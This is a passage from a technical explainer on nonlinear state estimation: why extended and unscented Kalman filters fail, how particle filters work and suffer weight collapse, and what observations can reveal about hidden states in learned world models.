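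The unscented filter fares no better, although it handles the curvature correctly. With a common choice of settings its three points lie at −3.46, 0 and 3.46, and it correctly predicts a reading with mean 4 and variance 33. But the two outer points give identical readings, so their contributions to $C$ cancel. The true covariance is also zero, because large readings go equally with large positive and large negative states. Computing $C$ more accurately would therefore not help. (An ensemble filter would usually get a small non-zero $C$ by chance, and would shift its members for no good reason.)

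The tests from linear filtering catch only the extended filter's failure. That filter predicts a reading of 0 with variance 1, so a reading of 4 gives a normalised innovation squared of 16, far above the expected value of 1. The unscented filter's prediction has the right mean and variance, so its normalised innovation squared averages 1, as it would for a correct filter.

Squared error does not detect either failure. The exact belief is symmetric about 0 for every reading, so its mean is always 0, which is also the estimate both filters give. Their mean squared error of 4 is the lowest possible here, and their normalised estimation error squared averages 1. Yet after a reading of 4, both give a 38% probability that the state is within one unit of zero, when the correct probability is about 0.5%. Detecting this error requires scoring the whole distribution or checking forecasts of something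 that depends on the size of $x$, such as the next reading.

The extended filter becomes overconfident once its estimate moves away from zero. If the prior mean is 0.5 instead of 0, a reading of 4 moves the estimate to 3.5 and cuts the variance to 0.8. The 95% interval then runs from about 1.75 to 5.25 but contains the state only about half the time. If the prior mean is −0.5, the same reading moves the estimate to −3.5.

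Gordon and colleagues found the same problem in a longer simulation, 50 steps of a strongly nonlinear system whose sensor measured $x^2/20$ plus noise. The extended filter's 95% region contained the true state at only about 30% of the steps. That percentage is rough because it comes from a single run, but chance can't reasonably explain such a large gap from 95%.

### The bootstrap particle filter

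Gordon and colleagues' alternative was a particle filter, which they named the bootstrap filter. Each particle is a complete guess at the state, and the method repeats three steps:

1. *Propagate.* Run every particle through the rule for change, drawing separate process noise for each.
2. *Weight.* Give each particle a weight proportional to $p(y_k \mid x_k)$, the probability of the new reading if that particle were the true state, and scale the weights to add up to one.
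3. *Resample.* Draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Then make all weights equal again.

The first step computes the prediction integral by simulation, and the other two apply Bayes' rule. The model doesn't have to be linear or Gaussian, but the designer must be able to sample from the starting distribution and the process noise, and to compute the probability of a reading given a state.

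For the squared sensor with a reading of 4, a particle at 2 or −2 has a relative weight of 1. The weight is about 0.01 for a particle at 1, 0.0003 for one at 0, and almost 0 for one at 3. Resampling therefore leaves two clusters, one around each peak. In the 50-step test, Gordon and colleagues' filter with 500 particles also produced a belief with two peaks at step 21, with the true state near the larger one. The true state fell just outside the filter's 95% region at only a couple of steps.

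The weights also show how much the filter has to work with. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Avitabile, Lord and Meddouni (2025), in *State and Parameter Estimation for a Neural Model of Local Field Potentials*, interpret the effective sample size as the number of independent, equally weighted samples that would give an approximation of the same quality. It is $N$ when all $N$ particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight. For four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared weights add up to $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$, so the effective sample size is $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$.

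Avitabile and colleagues resample only when this number falls to half the number of particles or less. The four particles would therefore be resampled, since 1.9 is less than 2. After resampling, the weights are equal and the formula gives 4, but this is a little misleading because each light particle has a 66% chance of disappearing. On average, only about two of the four original particles survive, some as several identical copies. Process noise then has to spread the copies apart. Gordon and colleagues warn that without process noise, all the particles may soon collapse onto a single value.

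Resampling can also destroy a peak that belongs in the belief. Suppose half the particles are near 2 and half near −2, and the readings always fit both groups equally well. Each resampling changes the split at random, and one group may die out. If the dynamics rarely carry a particle across zero, that group won't come back soon. The loss doesn't show up in the effective sample size, because the remaining particles fit the readings just as well.

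In a simulation with squared observations, *Nonlinear Filtering with Brenier Optimal Transport Maps* (2023) found that a particle filter missed one of the posterior's two peaks for long stretches, while an ensemble Kalman filter gave a single bell curve. *Generative models for simulation based filtering* (2026) found much the same in a similar system. It also tested several filters that use neural networks to move equally weighted particles to where the observation implies they should be, and all but one recovered both peaks.

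### What more particles can buy

The main theoretical result is that the approximation becomes exact as the number of particles grows. For any well-behaved function $g$ of the state, such as its mean or the probability of some region,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, g(x_i) \to \int g(x)\, p(x \mid y_{1:k})\, dx \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

A particle filter's typical error usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of particles, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many particles. The ensemble Kalman filter has no such guarantee. In *Nonlinear Filtering with Brenier Optimal Transport Maps*, the ensemble Kalman filter's error stayed the same as the number of particles increased, while the particle filter's error fell.

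This guarantee, like the Kalman filter's, assumes that the written model is right. It also doesn't establish how many particles are enough. Gordon and colleagues thought it very difficult to prove anything precise about the number needed. In their 50-step test, they ran the filter again with more particles and found no visible difference.

A more precise sensor can make a particle filter worse. Tsampourakis and Elvira simulated a turning target with a four-variable state and a sensor that measured range and bearing. With 100,000 particles and a measurement variance of 0.025, the mean squared error was 0.03. When they reduced the variance a thousandfold, the error rose to about 21, although it varied a lot between runs. A single extended Kalman filter had an error of about 0.2 under the same conditions. The likelihood had become so narrow that hardly any particles fell inside it, and after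 resampling the filter could settle on a wrong position with high confidence.

### Weight collapse

The same thing happens with ordinary sensors if there are enough of them. Snyder, Bengtsson, Bickel and colleagues (2008), in *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering*, studied nearly the simplest possible case, in which every component of the state is independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and a separate sensor measures each one with independent Gaussian errors. For a 200-dimensional state, the particle filter needed at least $10^{11}$ particles.

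A Kalman filter solves this problem exactly, as 200 separate one-variable updates. The particle filter performs poorly because each particle is a guess at all 200 components at once, and a particle that is accurate for 150 of them can still be inaccurate for the other 50. Gordon and colleagues had expected independent components to be the easiest case, in which the required number of particles would not grow with dimension. That would be true if the filter updated and resampled each component separately, but the standard filter gives one weight to the whole particle.

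The logarithm of a particle's weight is a sum with one term for each sensor, up to a constant. Its variance across particles, $\tau^2$, therefore grows with the number of sensors, and taking the exponential turns moderate differences in the sum into enormous differences in weight. Snyder, in *Particle filters, the "optimal" proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives an approximation for the largest weight when $\tau$ is large:

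$$E\left(\frac{1}{w_{\max}}\right) \approx 1 + \frac{\sqrt{2 \log N}}{\tau}$$

If the sensor errors also have variance 1, each component adds 2.5 to $\tau^2$ on average, so 200 components give 500. The formula gives a largest weight of about 0.86 with 1,000 particles, and still about 0.81 with a million. To keep the largest weight fixed, $\log N$ has to grow in proportion to $\tau^2$, so doubling the number of components squares the number of particles needed. If 200 components need $10^{11}$ particles, 400 would need about $10^{22}$.

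Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved for the Gaussian case that the largest weight tends to one unless the number of particles grows exponentially with dimension. But the dimension of the state is only a rough guide to how many particles are needed. In Snyder and colleagues' theory, that number depends on the variance of the log likelihood, which also varies with how precise the sensors are and how strongly the components depend on one another. A large state whose components mostly move together may need fewer particles than a smaller one whose components move independently.

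Resampling can't fix collapsed weights, since it only copies particles according to those weights. It works better to use the new reading when moving the particles, so that more of them land where the likelihood is high. One version of this method, the "optimal" proposal, cut $\tau^2$ by a factor of five in one of Snyder's examples. That can make an otherwise infeasible problem feasible, but the number of particles required still grows exponentially, and the method doesn't help if the dynamics have no noise.

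### Mixing Gaussians and particles

Gaussian filters fail when a function curves too much across the width of the belief, and particle filters fail when too few particles land where the probability is high. A natural compromise is to represent the belief with many Gaussians, each narrow enough that the function is nearly linear across it but wide enough to cover more of the state space than a particle.

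Tsampourakis and Elvira's filter does this with a simple identity. To split a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, choose a smaller covariance $\Delta$ and draw centres $z_i$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma - \Delta$. Then

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z_i, \Delta)$$

When $\Delta = \Sigma$, the method is an ordinary Gaussian filter (or several in parallel). As $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, the pieces become points and the method becomes a bootstrap particle filter. For values in between, each piece gets its own extended or unscented Kalman update and a weight based on how well it predicted the reading.

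This would work for the squared sensor. If we split the prior, which has variance 4, into pieces with variance 0.25, the sensor's slope is 4 at a piece centred at 2, so the reading updates that piece. The slope is still 0 at a piece centred at 0, but that piece predicts the reading so badly that its weight almost vanishes, and the resulting posterior has two peaks. Tsampourakis and Elvira also derive a rule that chooses the width of the pieces by balancing the error from linearising against the error from random sampling. At a mean of zero, where the tangent is flat and linearising fails, the rule sets the width to zero, which turns the pieces into particles.

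In the tracking test, their filter with 100 components had an error of about 0.01 with the most precise sensor, against about 21 for 100,000 particles. It did not win everywhere. With the noisiest sensor its error was about 7, while the large particle filter's was 0.8. It did assign much higher probability to the true state at all three noise levels, which suggests that its stated uncertainty was more realistic. The filters all knew the target's motion model in advance, so the test does not show how well any of them copes with a wrong one. (Other researchers learn the models from data: Röstel and Bäuml (2026), in *Denoising Particle Filters*, do so for both the dynamics and the sensors.)

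### A reference with errors of its own

The Kalman filter computes the exact belief for a linear-Gaussian system, so any gap between its belief and a network's is the network's error. In nonlinear systems, the reference belief is usually itself an approximation, so the gap also includes that approximation's error. For example, *Nonlinear Filtering with Brenier Optimal Transport Maps* scored its filters against an "exact" posterior that was approximated with 100,000 particles.

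*Generative models for simulation based filtering* used a million particles for a three-variable system, but the researchers considered a plain particle filter unreliable for their higher-dimensional test with squared observations. They had built that test system from independent two-variable blocks, so they could avoid weight collapse by running a separate filter with 100,000 particles on each block and combining the results. Several objects colliding in front of a camera can't be split up this cleanly, because collisions make their states depend on each other.

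The same paper also measured how far a fresh sample of limited size, drawn from the reference, would lie from it by chance, and treated that distance as the lowest error any filter could be expected to reach. This accounts for the finite size of the sample being scored, but a peak missing from the reference would be missing from the fresh sample too. Rerunning the whole reference filter with new random numbers is a stronger check. If one run keeps the peak at 2 and another keeps the one at −2, a network whose output has both peaks may be more accurate than either run.

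In a simulator, one can also compare the network and the particle filter with the true state. If the written model generated the data, the mean of the exact belief still has the lowest possible squared error. A network whose error is reliably larger than the particle filter's is therefore suboptimal, even if the filter is too. If the network's error is reliably smaller, the filter is suboptimal, and the network's distance from it no longer measures the network's mistakes.

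## What observations alone can reveal about a hidden state

The filters described so far use a model that somebody has written down. A learned world model has to infer its rules from data, so it matters how much the data can determine. In linear system identification, engineers know precisely what the readings cannot determine. For nonlinear systems, several recent theorems give conditions under which a trained network must recover the true hidden variables, apart from a rotation or another simple transformation, but those conditions exclude most of the problems that people use filters for.

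### Fitting a linear model

Suppose an engineer has a long record of readings and knows that a linear system with $n$ hidden variables produced them, but does not know $F$, $H$ or the noise covariances $Q$ and $R$.

One standard method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at these matrices and alternates two steps. The expectation step treats the guess as correct and runs a Kalman filter forwards and a smoother backwards through the record, which gives a mean and covariance for the hidden state at every moment. The maximisation step then treats those estimates as data, regressing each state on the one before to get a new $F$ and each reading on its state to get a new $H$, and estimating $Q$ and $R$ from the residuals. The regressions must account for the remaining uncertainty about the states, or the noise estimates will be wrong. The likelihood of the readings never falls between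 rounds, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

Subspace identification needs no initial guess. It relies on the Markov property. Write $x$ for the current state, and stack several past readings into a vector $y^-$ and several future ones into $y^+$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y^+, y^-) = \mathcal{O}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x, y^-)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the stacked matrix from the observability check, with one block ($H$, $HF$, $HF^2$ and so on) for each future reading. It has $n$ columns, so the covariance matrix has rank at most $n$, however many readings go into it. With 20 past and 20 future positions of the cart, the covariance matrix has 400 entries, but every column is a combination of the same two vectors. A singular value decomposition finds the rank, which gives the number of hidden variables, and splits the matrix into two factors. The engineer can then take $H$ from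 the top block of $\mathcal{O}$ and work out $F$ from how each block leads to the next.

The split is not unique, because the factors $\mathcal{O}T^{-1}$ and $T\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y^-)$ have the same product for any invertible $n \times n$ matrix $T$. Expectation-maximisation has the same ambiguity, and which solution it reaches depends on the initial guess. A better algorithm would not help, because the readings contain no information about which $T$ to choose.

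### Why no reading reveals the coordinates

To prove this, take the linear model $x_k = Fx_{k-1} + w_k$ and $y_k = Hx_k + v_k$, choose any invertible matrix $T$, and define new hidden variables $\tilde{x}_k = Tx_k$. Multiplying the first equation by $T$ and substituting $x_k = T^{-1}\tilde{x}_k$ gives

$$\tilde{x}_k = (TFT^{-1})\,\tilde{x}_{k-1} + Tw_k, \qquad y_k = (HT^{-1})\,\tilde{x}_k + v_k$$

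This is another linear state-space model. Its process noise has covariance $TQT^\top$, and its starting state has mean $Tm_0$ and covariance $TP_0T^\top$. But the readings $y_k$ are the same as before for every sequence of random errors, so they have the same distribution under both models, and no amount of data can distinguish them. This argument works for any noise distribution.

The Kalman filters for the two models also produce identical innovations. The second filter's gain is $TK_k$ and its estimates are $Tm_k$. The normalised estimation error squared is the same for both filters if each is scored in its own coordinates, because the $T$ in the errors cancels the $T$ in the covariance.

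Changing the coordinates of the hidden state does not alter the forecasts or the eigenvalues of $F$, which determine how quickly a disturbance dies away and whether the system oscillates. But a statement such as "the second hidden variable is a velocity" no longer holds after the change.

### The cart in two sets of coordinates

If we measure the cart's velocity in metres per step, the time step in the transition matrix becomes 1. With position and velocity as the state and only position observed,

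$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now replace the velocity with the sum of position and velocity. The matrix for this change, and the new model, are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad TFT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad HT^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the cart is at 3 metres and moves half a metre per step, with no random pushes. In the original coordinates, the state goes from $(3, 0.5)$ to $(3.5, 0.5)$ to $(4, 0.5)$. In the new coordinates, it goes from $(3, 3.5)$ to $(3.5, 4)$ to $(4, 4.5)$. The sensor reads 3, 3.5 and 4 in both cases.

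The new coordinates are both positions. The first is where the cart is now, and the second is where it will be one step later if nothing pushes it. Plotting them one at a time would not show the velocity, but it equals the second coordinate minus the first, so a linear probe with weights $-1$ and $1$ would recover it exactly.

*Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) arrives at the same transition matrix for a body pushed by a known force, with both coordinates multiplied by the body's mass. The paper removes the ambiguity by requiring every learned transition matrix to have this shape, in which only the bottom row is free. Under the paper's conditions, training recovers the bottom row exactly and the hidden variables up to a common scale factor. The requirement selects one of the many coordinate systems that would fit the data, so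 it is a convention the modeller imposes.

The cart fails one of those conditions, that the bottom row must not add up to 1, because its entries are $-1$ and $2$. Adding the same constant to both coordinates therefore leaves the equations unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data where on the rail position zero lies. This matters little, since the laws of motion are the same all along the rail.

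### Process noise that the readings cannot determine

Even if $F$ and $H$ are known, the readings may not determine $Q$. Mehra's 1970 paper, the source of the whiteness test, showed that for systems with constant matrices its method can recover at most $n \times r$ unknown entries of $Q$, where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $r$ is the number of measurements in each reading. The limit for the cart is two, so the method cannot recover all three separate entries of its symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix $Q$.

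Write $p_k$ for the cart's position, $v_k$ for its velocity and $w_k$ for a random push with variance $q$. In what we can call the delayed model, a push changes the velocity at once and the position one step later:

$$p_k = p_{k-1} + v_{k-1}, \qquad v_k = v_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & q \end{pmatrix}$$

In the immediate model, the push changes both at once:

$$p_k = p_{k-1} + v_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad v_k = v_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} q & q \\ q & q \end{pmatrix}$$

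In the delayed model, the velocity is the distance the cart will cover in the next step, while in the immediate model it is the distance covered in the step just finished. In both models, the distance covered changes by a fresh push of variance $q$ from one step to the next. If the starting distributions match suitably, the positions have exactly the same distribution in both models, and so do the readings.

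The two Kalman filters have the same gains and innovations and give the same estimates of position and velocity. But the delayed model's filter has a velocity variance larger by $q$, because its velocity includes a push that has not yet moved the cart. Each filter is calibrated for its own definition of velocity. A designer can't tell from the readings which variance is right without first choosing a definition. The designer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that pushes never change the position directly, but can't test that assumption from the readings.

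Mehra's paper also showed that one can find the steady gain without determining $Q$, which is consistent with the two filters having the same gain. Forecasting well therefore takes less information about the noise than computing the correct covariance of the hidden state.

### Ruling out curved coordinates

The argument about coordinates also applies to nonlinear systems. If the state changes by a function $f$ and the sensor applies a function $g$, any invertible function $\psi$ gives new hidden variables $\psi(x)$, a new transition $\psi \circ f \circ \psi^{-1}$ and a new sensor function $g \circ \psi^{-1}$, all with the same observations. The problem is worse than in the linear case because one of the new coordinates could mix position and velocity in a way that no linear probe could undo.

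A theorem can rule out such distortions only if it assumes that the system has a property they would destroy. Hidden variables are identifiable up to a set of transformations if the assumptions and the distribution of the observations determine them except for a transformation in that set.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) assumes Gaussian process noise with the same covariance in every state. It also assumes that $f$ is invertible, that the observations have no noise, and that $g$ is injective, meaning that two different states never produce the same observation.

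Their method trains an encoder $h$ together with a dynamics model $\hat{f}$. The encoder turns an observation into a latent state, and the dynamics model predicts the next one. The system then has to pick out the true next observation from a crowd of others taken from the same record. It scores each candidate by the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the candidate's latent state, with a correction for how common the candidate is. At the best possible score, with unlimited data, the theorem gives

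$$h(g(x)) = Lx + b, \qquad \hat{f}(x) = L f\big(L^{-1}(x - b)\big) + b$$

for some invertible matrix $L$ and constant vector $b$. The network therefore recovers the hidden variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and recovers the dynamics correctly in those coordinates. For linear dynamics, the learned matrix is $LFL^{-1}$, which is the same ambiguity as for the cart.

The constant noise rules out curvature. The score is optimal only if squared distance in the latent space matches the log-probability of the next state, which for Gaussian noise is also a squared distance. If the encoder stretched one region of the state space more than another, the noise would look larger there, and squared distance could not be the right score in both regions.

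The dynamics model is essential too. In a simulated three-variable linear system, González Laiz and colleagues recovered the hidden variables with an $R^2$ of 0.99 when they trained a linear dynamics model alongside the encoder, and 0.74 when they left it out. (Leaving it out did much less harm when the noise was large compared with the movement of the system.)

Recovering the variables doesn't guarantee good dynamics in practice, however. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the method recovered the three hidden variables with an $R^2$ of 0.94. But the learned dynamics predicted ten steps ahead with an $R^2$ of only 0.34, worse than the 0.56 from assuming that the state doesn't change. The theorem guarantees correct dynamics only at the global optimum, and only if the dynamics model, which was piecewise linear here, can represent the true function.

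### The LeJEPA theorem

LeJEPA is a joint-embedding method that trains an encoder to give successive observations similar embeddings. To prevent collapse, it also trains the embeddings to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that in a certain kind of world, this objective determines the hidden state up to a rotation.

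In that world there are $N$ independent hidden variables, each with a standard normal distribution. Each variable $z$ moves to its next value $z'$ by the rule

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. All variables share the same $\rho$. An unknown function turns the $N$ variables into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into $N$ numbers. Writing $z$ now for all $N$ variables together and $h(z)$ for the encoder's output, the theorem is that

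$$E\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \ge 2(1-\rho)N$$

whenever the output has a standard Gaussian distribution, and that equality holds only if $h(z) = Qz$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. (This $Q$ has nothing to do with process noise.)

The proof depends on what distortion does to correlation. Because each output has a fixed variance, bringing successive outputs closer together is the same as increasing their correlation. Any output can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and for Gaussian variables these parts can be chosen to be uncorrelated with one another, both at the same moment and between successive moments. The linear part has correlation $\rho$ from one view to the next, the quadratic part $\rho^2$, the cubic part $\rho^3$. If the parts make up fractions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of the variance, the total correlation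 is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho$$

Equality requires $w_1 = 1$, so the best output is purely linear. With $\rho = 0.9$, for example, an output that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.891$. Its expected squared distance between successive views is $2(1 - 0.891) = 0.218$, compared with a minimum of 0.2.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let $\delta$ be the alignment gap, the amount by which the squared distance exceeds its minimum, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the covariance of the outputs is from the identity matrix. Then some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

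$$E\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The 90% linear output has $\delta = 0.018$. If the covariance is perfect ($\varepsilon = 0$), then $D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1$ and the bound is $0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11$. The actual error is about 0.103, so the bound is quite tight. For a single hidden variable with variance 1, an error of 0.11 is 11% of the variance. With ten such variables and the same total gap, the error would average about 1% of the variance per variable.

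The bound becomes much weaker when successive observations are very similar. At $\rho = 0.99$, a gap of 0.018 gives $D \approx 0.91$ and a bound of about 1.7, which is useless for a variable with variance 1. The minimum squared distance is then only 0.02, so training must reduce the gap to a small fraction of 0.02 for the bound to be useful. Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart can easily be this similar.

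A converse theorem covers the wider class of worlds in which the hidden variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and receive additive noise. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear in such a world, the hidden variables must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most persistent feature of a variable is a monotonic but generally nonlinear function of it.

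Gaussian variables alone are not enough, either. Klindt and colleagues give examples of discrete-time worlds that have Gaussian variables but a different transition rule, and their proof does not apply to these. The shared $\rho$ also matters. If a slow variable has a correlation of 0.9 and a fast one has 0.7, the quadratic part of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than the fast variable's. The encoder can then score better by using an output to encode the slow variable's square instead of the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their experiments.

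Real data may not meet these conditions. With images of a simulated two-jointed arm, a linear map from the true angles explained 95% of the variance in the encoder's output when the angles followed the Gaussian rule, but no more than about 50% when they came from a control policy.

### The remaining rotation

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from zero, so it looks the same from every direction. Take two hidden variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the LeJEPA world and mix them:

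$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent and standard normal, and each follows the same transition rule with the same $\rho$. Any objective that depends only on the distribution of the latent variables over time therefore scores $(z_1, z_2)$ and $(u_1, u_2)$ equally. If $z_1$ is a lamp's position and $z_2$ its brightness, an encoder that outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ is as good by LeJEPA's standard as one that separates position from brightness.

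Different rates of change would reveal the mixing if the modeller also assumed that the variables evolve independently. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 between successive values of the original variables, the covariance between the next value of $u_1$ and the current value of $u_2$ would be 0.05 instead of zero. But if the variables may influence one another, as position and velocity do, the mixtures are another pair of interacting variables. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, note that for interacting variables with constant Gaussian noise, temporal structure alone cannot determine the rotation.

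A rotation of the latent state doesn't harm a linear probe, which can undo it. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner also gets the same plan at the same cost in rotated coordinates, as long as the true dynamics are expressed in those coordinates and the cost depends only on quantities that a rotation preserves, such as distances. The rotation does matter to anyone who wants to change one latent variable without changing the others.

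The rotation can be detectable when the variables are non-Gaussian. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent coin flips, each $-1$ or $1$. Each mixture then takes three values instead of two, and the mixtures are no longer independent, because one is always zero when the other is not. However, the LeJEPA proof relies on the variables being Gaussian to rule out curvature, and that same property makes the axes unidentifiable.

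Noise that changes over time can also reveal the axes, even if it is Gaussian at any given moment. If a gust of wind raises the noise variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 4 and leaves that of $z_2$ at 1, the noises in the two mixtures acquire a covariance of 1.5. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) uses noise that varies with known conditions or depends on its own previous value. If the noise varies enough, the method recovers both the hidden variables and the transition function, except that the variables may be reordered and each may be transformed by an invertible function. That function may be nonlinear, so a learned coordinate could be the cube of a position. A linear probe would then recover the position only roughly, even though the coordinate determines it exactly.

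*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, based on sparsity. It starts with an encoder that already satisfies the LeJEPA theorem and examines which parts of the observation each latent variable affects, called the variable's dependency footprint. Suppose a lamp's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and its brightness affects pixels 2 and 3, for a total of four dependencies. If the latent variables were instead two mixtures of position and brightness, each would affect all three pixels, for a total of six.

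DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. A theorem shows that this rotation recovers every hidden variable up to order and sign, provided that no two footprints are identical and that the effects of different variables on a pixel never cancel exactly in a fixed mixture. Footprints may overlap, and one may even contain another. If two are identical, every mixture of the two variables has the same number of dependencies, and the method can recover only the pair as a whole. The theorem concerns the number of dependencies, but in practice Zheng and colleagues estimate each effect from nearby data points and minimise the sum of the absolute effects. This usually leads to a similar answer but could in principle select a different rotation.

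Tolle and colleagues use interventions and don't need the LeJEPA conditions. The process noise in their model is Gaussian with constant covariance, which first reduces the ambiguity to an affine map, much as in González Laiz and colleagues' work. An experimenter then applies known inputs that control some of the hidden variables. During a hard intervention, a controlled variable's next value depends on the input and fresh noise, but not on the previous state.

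Suppose a learned coordinate mixes $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the experimenter takes over only $z_1$. The coordinate still depends on the past through $z_2$, but the model allows each coordinate only normal dynamics or a complete break with the past, and the mixture fits neither. If for every pair of variables there is an intervention that takes over exactly one of them, the hidden variables are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which variables an input affects. The theorem assumes that the system can reach every possible state under every kind of intervention, which no finite experiment will achieve.

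### Sensors that show only part of the state

One reading of the cart's position contains no information about its velocity. These theorems for nonlinear sensors all assume that a single noise-free observation determines the whole state, although Zhang and Xie also allow a window of observations.

| Work | What it assumes beyond a revealing sensor | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| González Laiz and colleagues | Invertible dynamics, constant Gaussian process noise | An affine map |
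| Klindt and colleagues | Independent Gaussian variables with the same linear transition rule | A rotation or reflection |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same, plus distinct footprints and no cancellation | Order and sign |
| Tolle and colleagues | Constant Gaussian process noise, interventions that separate every pair | Order, scale and shift |
| Hızlı and colleagues | Process noise that varies enough with known conditions or its own past | Order and an invertible function of each variable |
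| Zhang and Xie | Linear dynamics in a fixed form, a known input | A common scale factor |

Klindt and colleagues do not list the assumption that a single observation determines $z$, but their conclusion requires it, because their encoder sees one observation at a time and could not otherwise output $Qz$. DSReg starts from the same conclusion, so it requires the assumption too. Hızlı and colleagues do state the assumption, but their own illustration is a video of a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the state includes two velocities that a single frame does not show.

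If every observation determined the state, the exact belief would shrink to a single point after each one. Earlier readings would add nothing to the estimate, so a filter would be unnecessary. These theorems address how to interpret observations that fully determine the state when the mapping from states to observations is unknown. A filter is useful when that mapping is known but each observation contains too little information to determine the state.

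Tolle and colleagues come closest to filtering, because they allow noise in the observations. A noisy reading leaves some uncertainty, which earlier readings can reduce. Under a mild condition on the noise, the data determine the distribution of the noise-free signals, and the rest of the proof uses that distribution. It does not reveal the noise-free signal at any particular moment, so estimating the current state still requires a filter. The proof also requires the noise-free signal to determine the whole state, which is not true for the cart.

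The usual remedy is to treat several successive readings as one observation. For the cart, the difference between two exact positions one step apart is the current velocity in the immediate model, but the velocity before the latest push in the delayed model. In the delayed model, even perfect position readings therefore leave the current velocity with a variance of $q$.

Sensor noise makes velocity harder to estimate. If each reading has an error of 3 centimetres, the difference between two readings has an error of about 4.2 centimetres. At ten readings a second, this gives a velocity error of 0.42 metres per second, nearly as large as the cart's speed of about half a metre per second. A longer window of readings reduces the error, but random pushes make older readings less relevant, so no window determines the current velocity exactly.

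In linear system identification, expectation-maximisation and subspace identification can both recover the model of a cart even if no sensor measures its velocity. They recover it up to the choice of coordinates (and, where Mehra's limit applies, up to the process noise). So the gap in the theory is for systems that are both nonlinear and partly observed, which includes most of what a camera records. A single video frame does not show how fast an object is moving, how heavy it is or what is behind it.

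González Laiz and colleagues tested the window on partly observed systems but left a full proof for future work. They suggest that for linear dynamics, a long window reveals the state if the transition matrix is invertible. But the system must be observable, and the cart with only a speedometer is not, even though its transition matrix is invertible.

Their experiments show that the window can work well when that condition holds. They simulated linear systems with six hidden variables and a sensor that gave only one independent measurement per step. The $R^2$ for the hidden variables was 0.16 with one observation, 0.66 with six (the fewest that could be enough without process noise), and 0.99 with 100. When the sensor was also nonlinear, the best average $R^2$ was 0.86.

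## When an internal state can be interpreted as a belief

A filter's state is a belief, so it includes both estimates of the hidden variables and the uncertainty about them. The designer of a Kalman filter decides what its numbers mean before it runs, whereas someone has to propose a meaning for a learned world model's internal state after training. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions under which such an interpretation is consistent.

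### Machines, maps and consistency

The theory defines a machine as anything with an internal state and a rule for updating it when an input arrives. Recurrent networks and Kalman filters are both machines in this sense. To interpret a machine, an observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The observer also chooses a model of how the hidden variable changes and produces the inputs.

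The two choices have to fit together. Write $c$ for the machine's state, $u(c, y)$ for its next state after input $y$, $b_c$ for the belief that the map assigns to $c$, and $p(x', y \mid x)$ for the model's probability that hidden state $x$ moves to $x'$ and produces $y$. For a machine with no randomness in its updates, the consistency condition is

$$b_{u(c,y)}(x') = \frac{\sum_x b_c(x)\, p(x', y \mid x)}{\sum_{x,\,x''} b_c(x)\, p(x'', y \mid x)}$$

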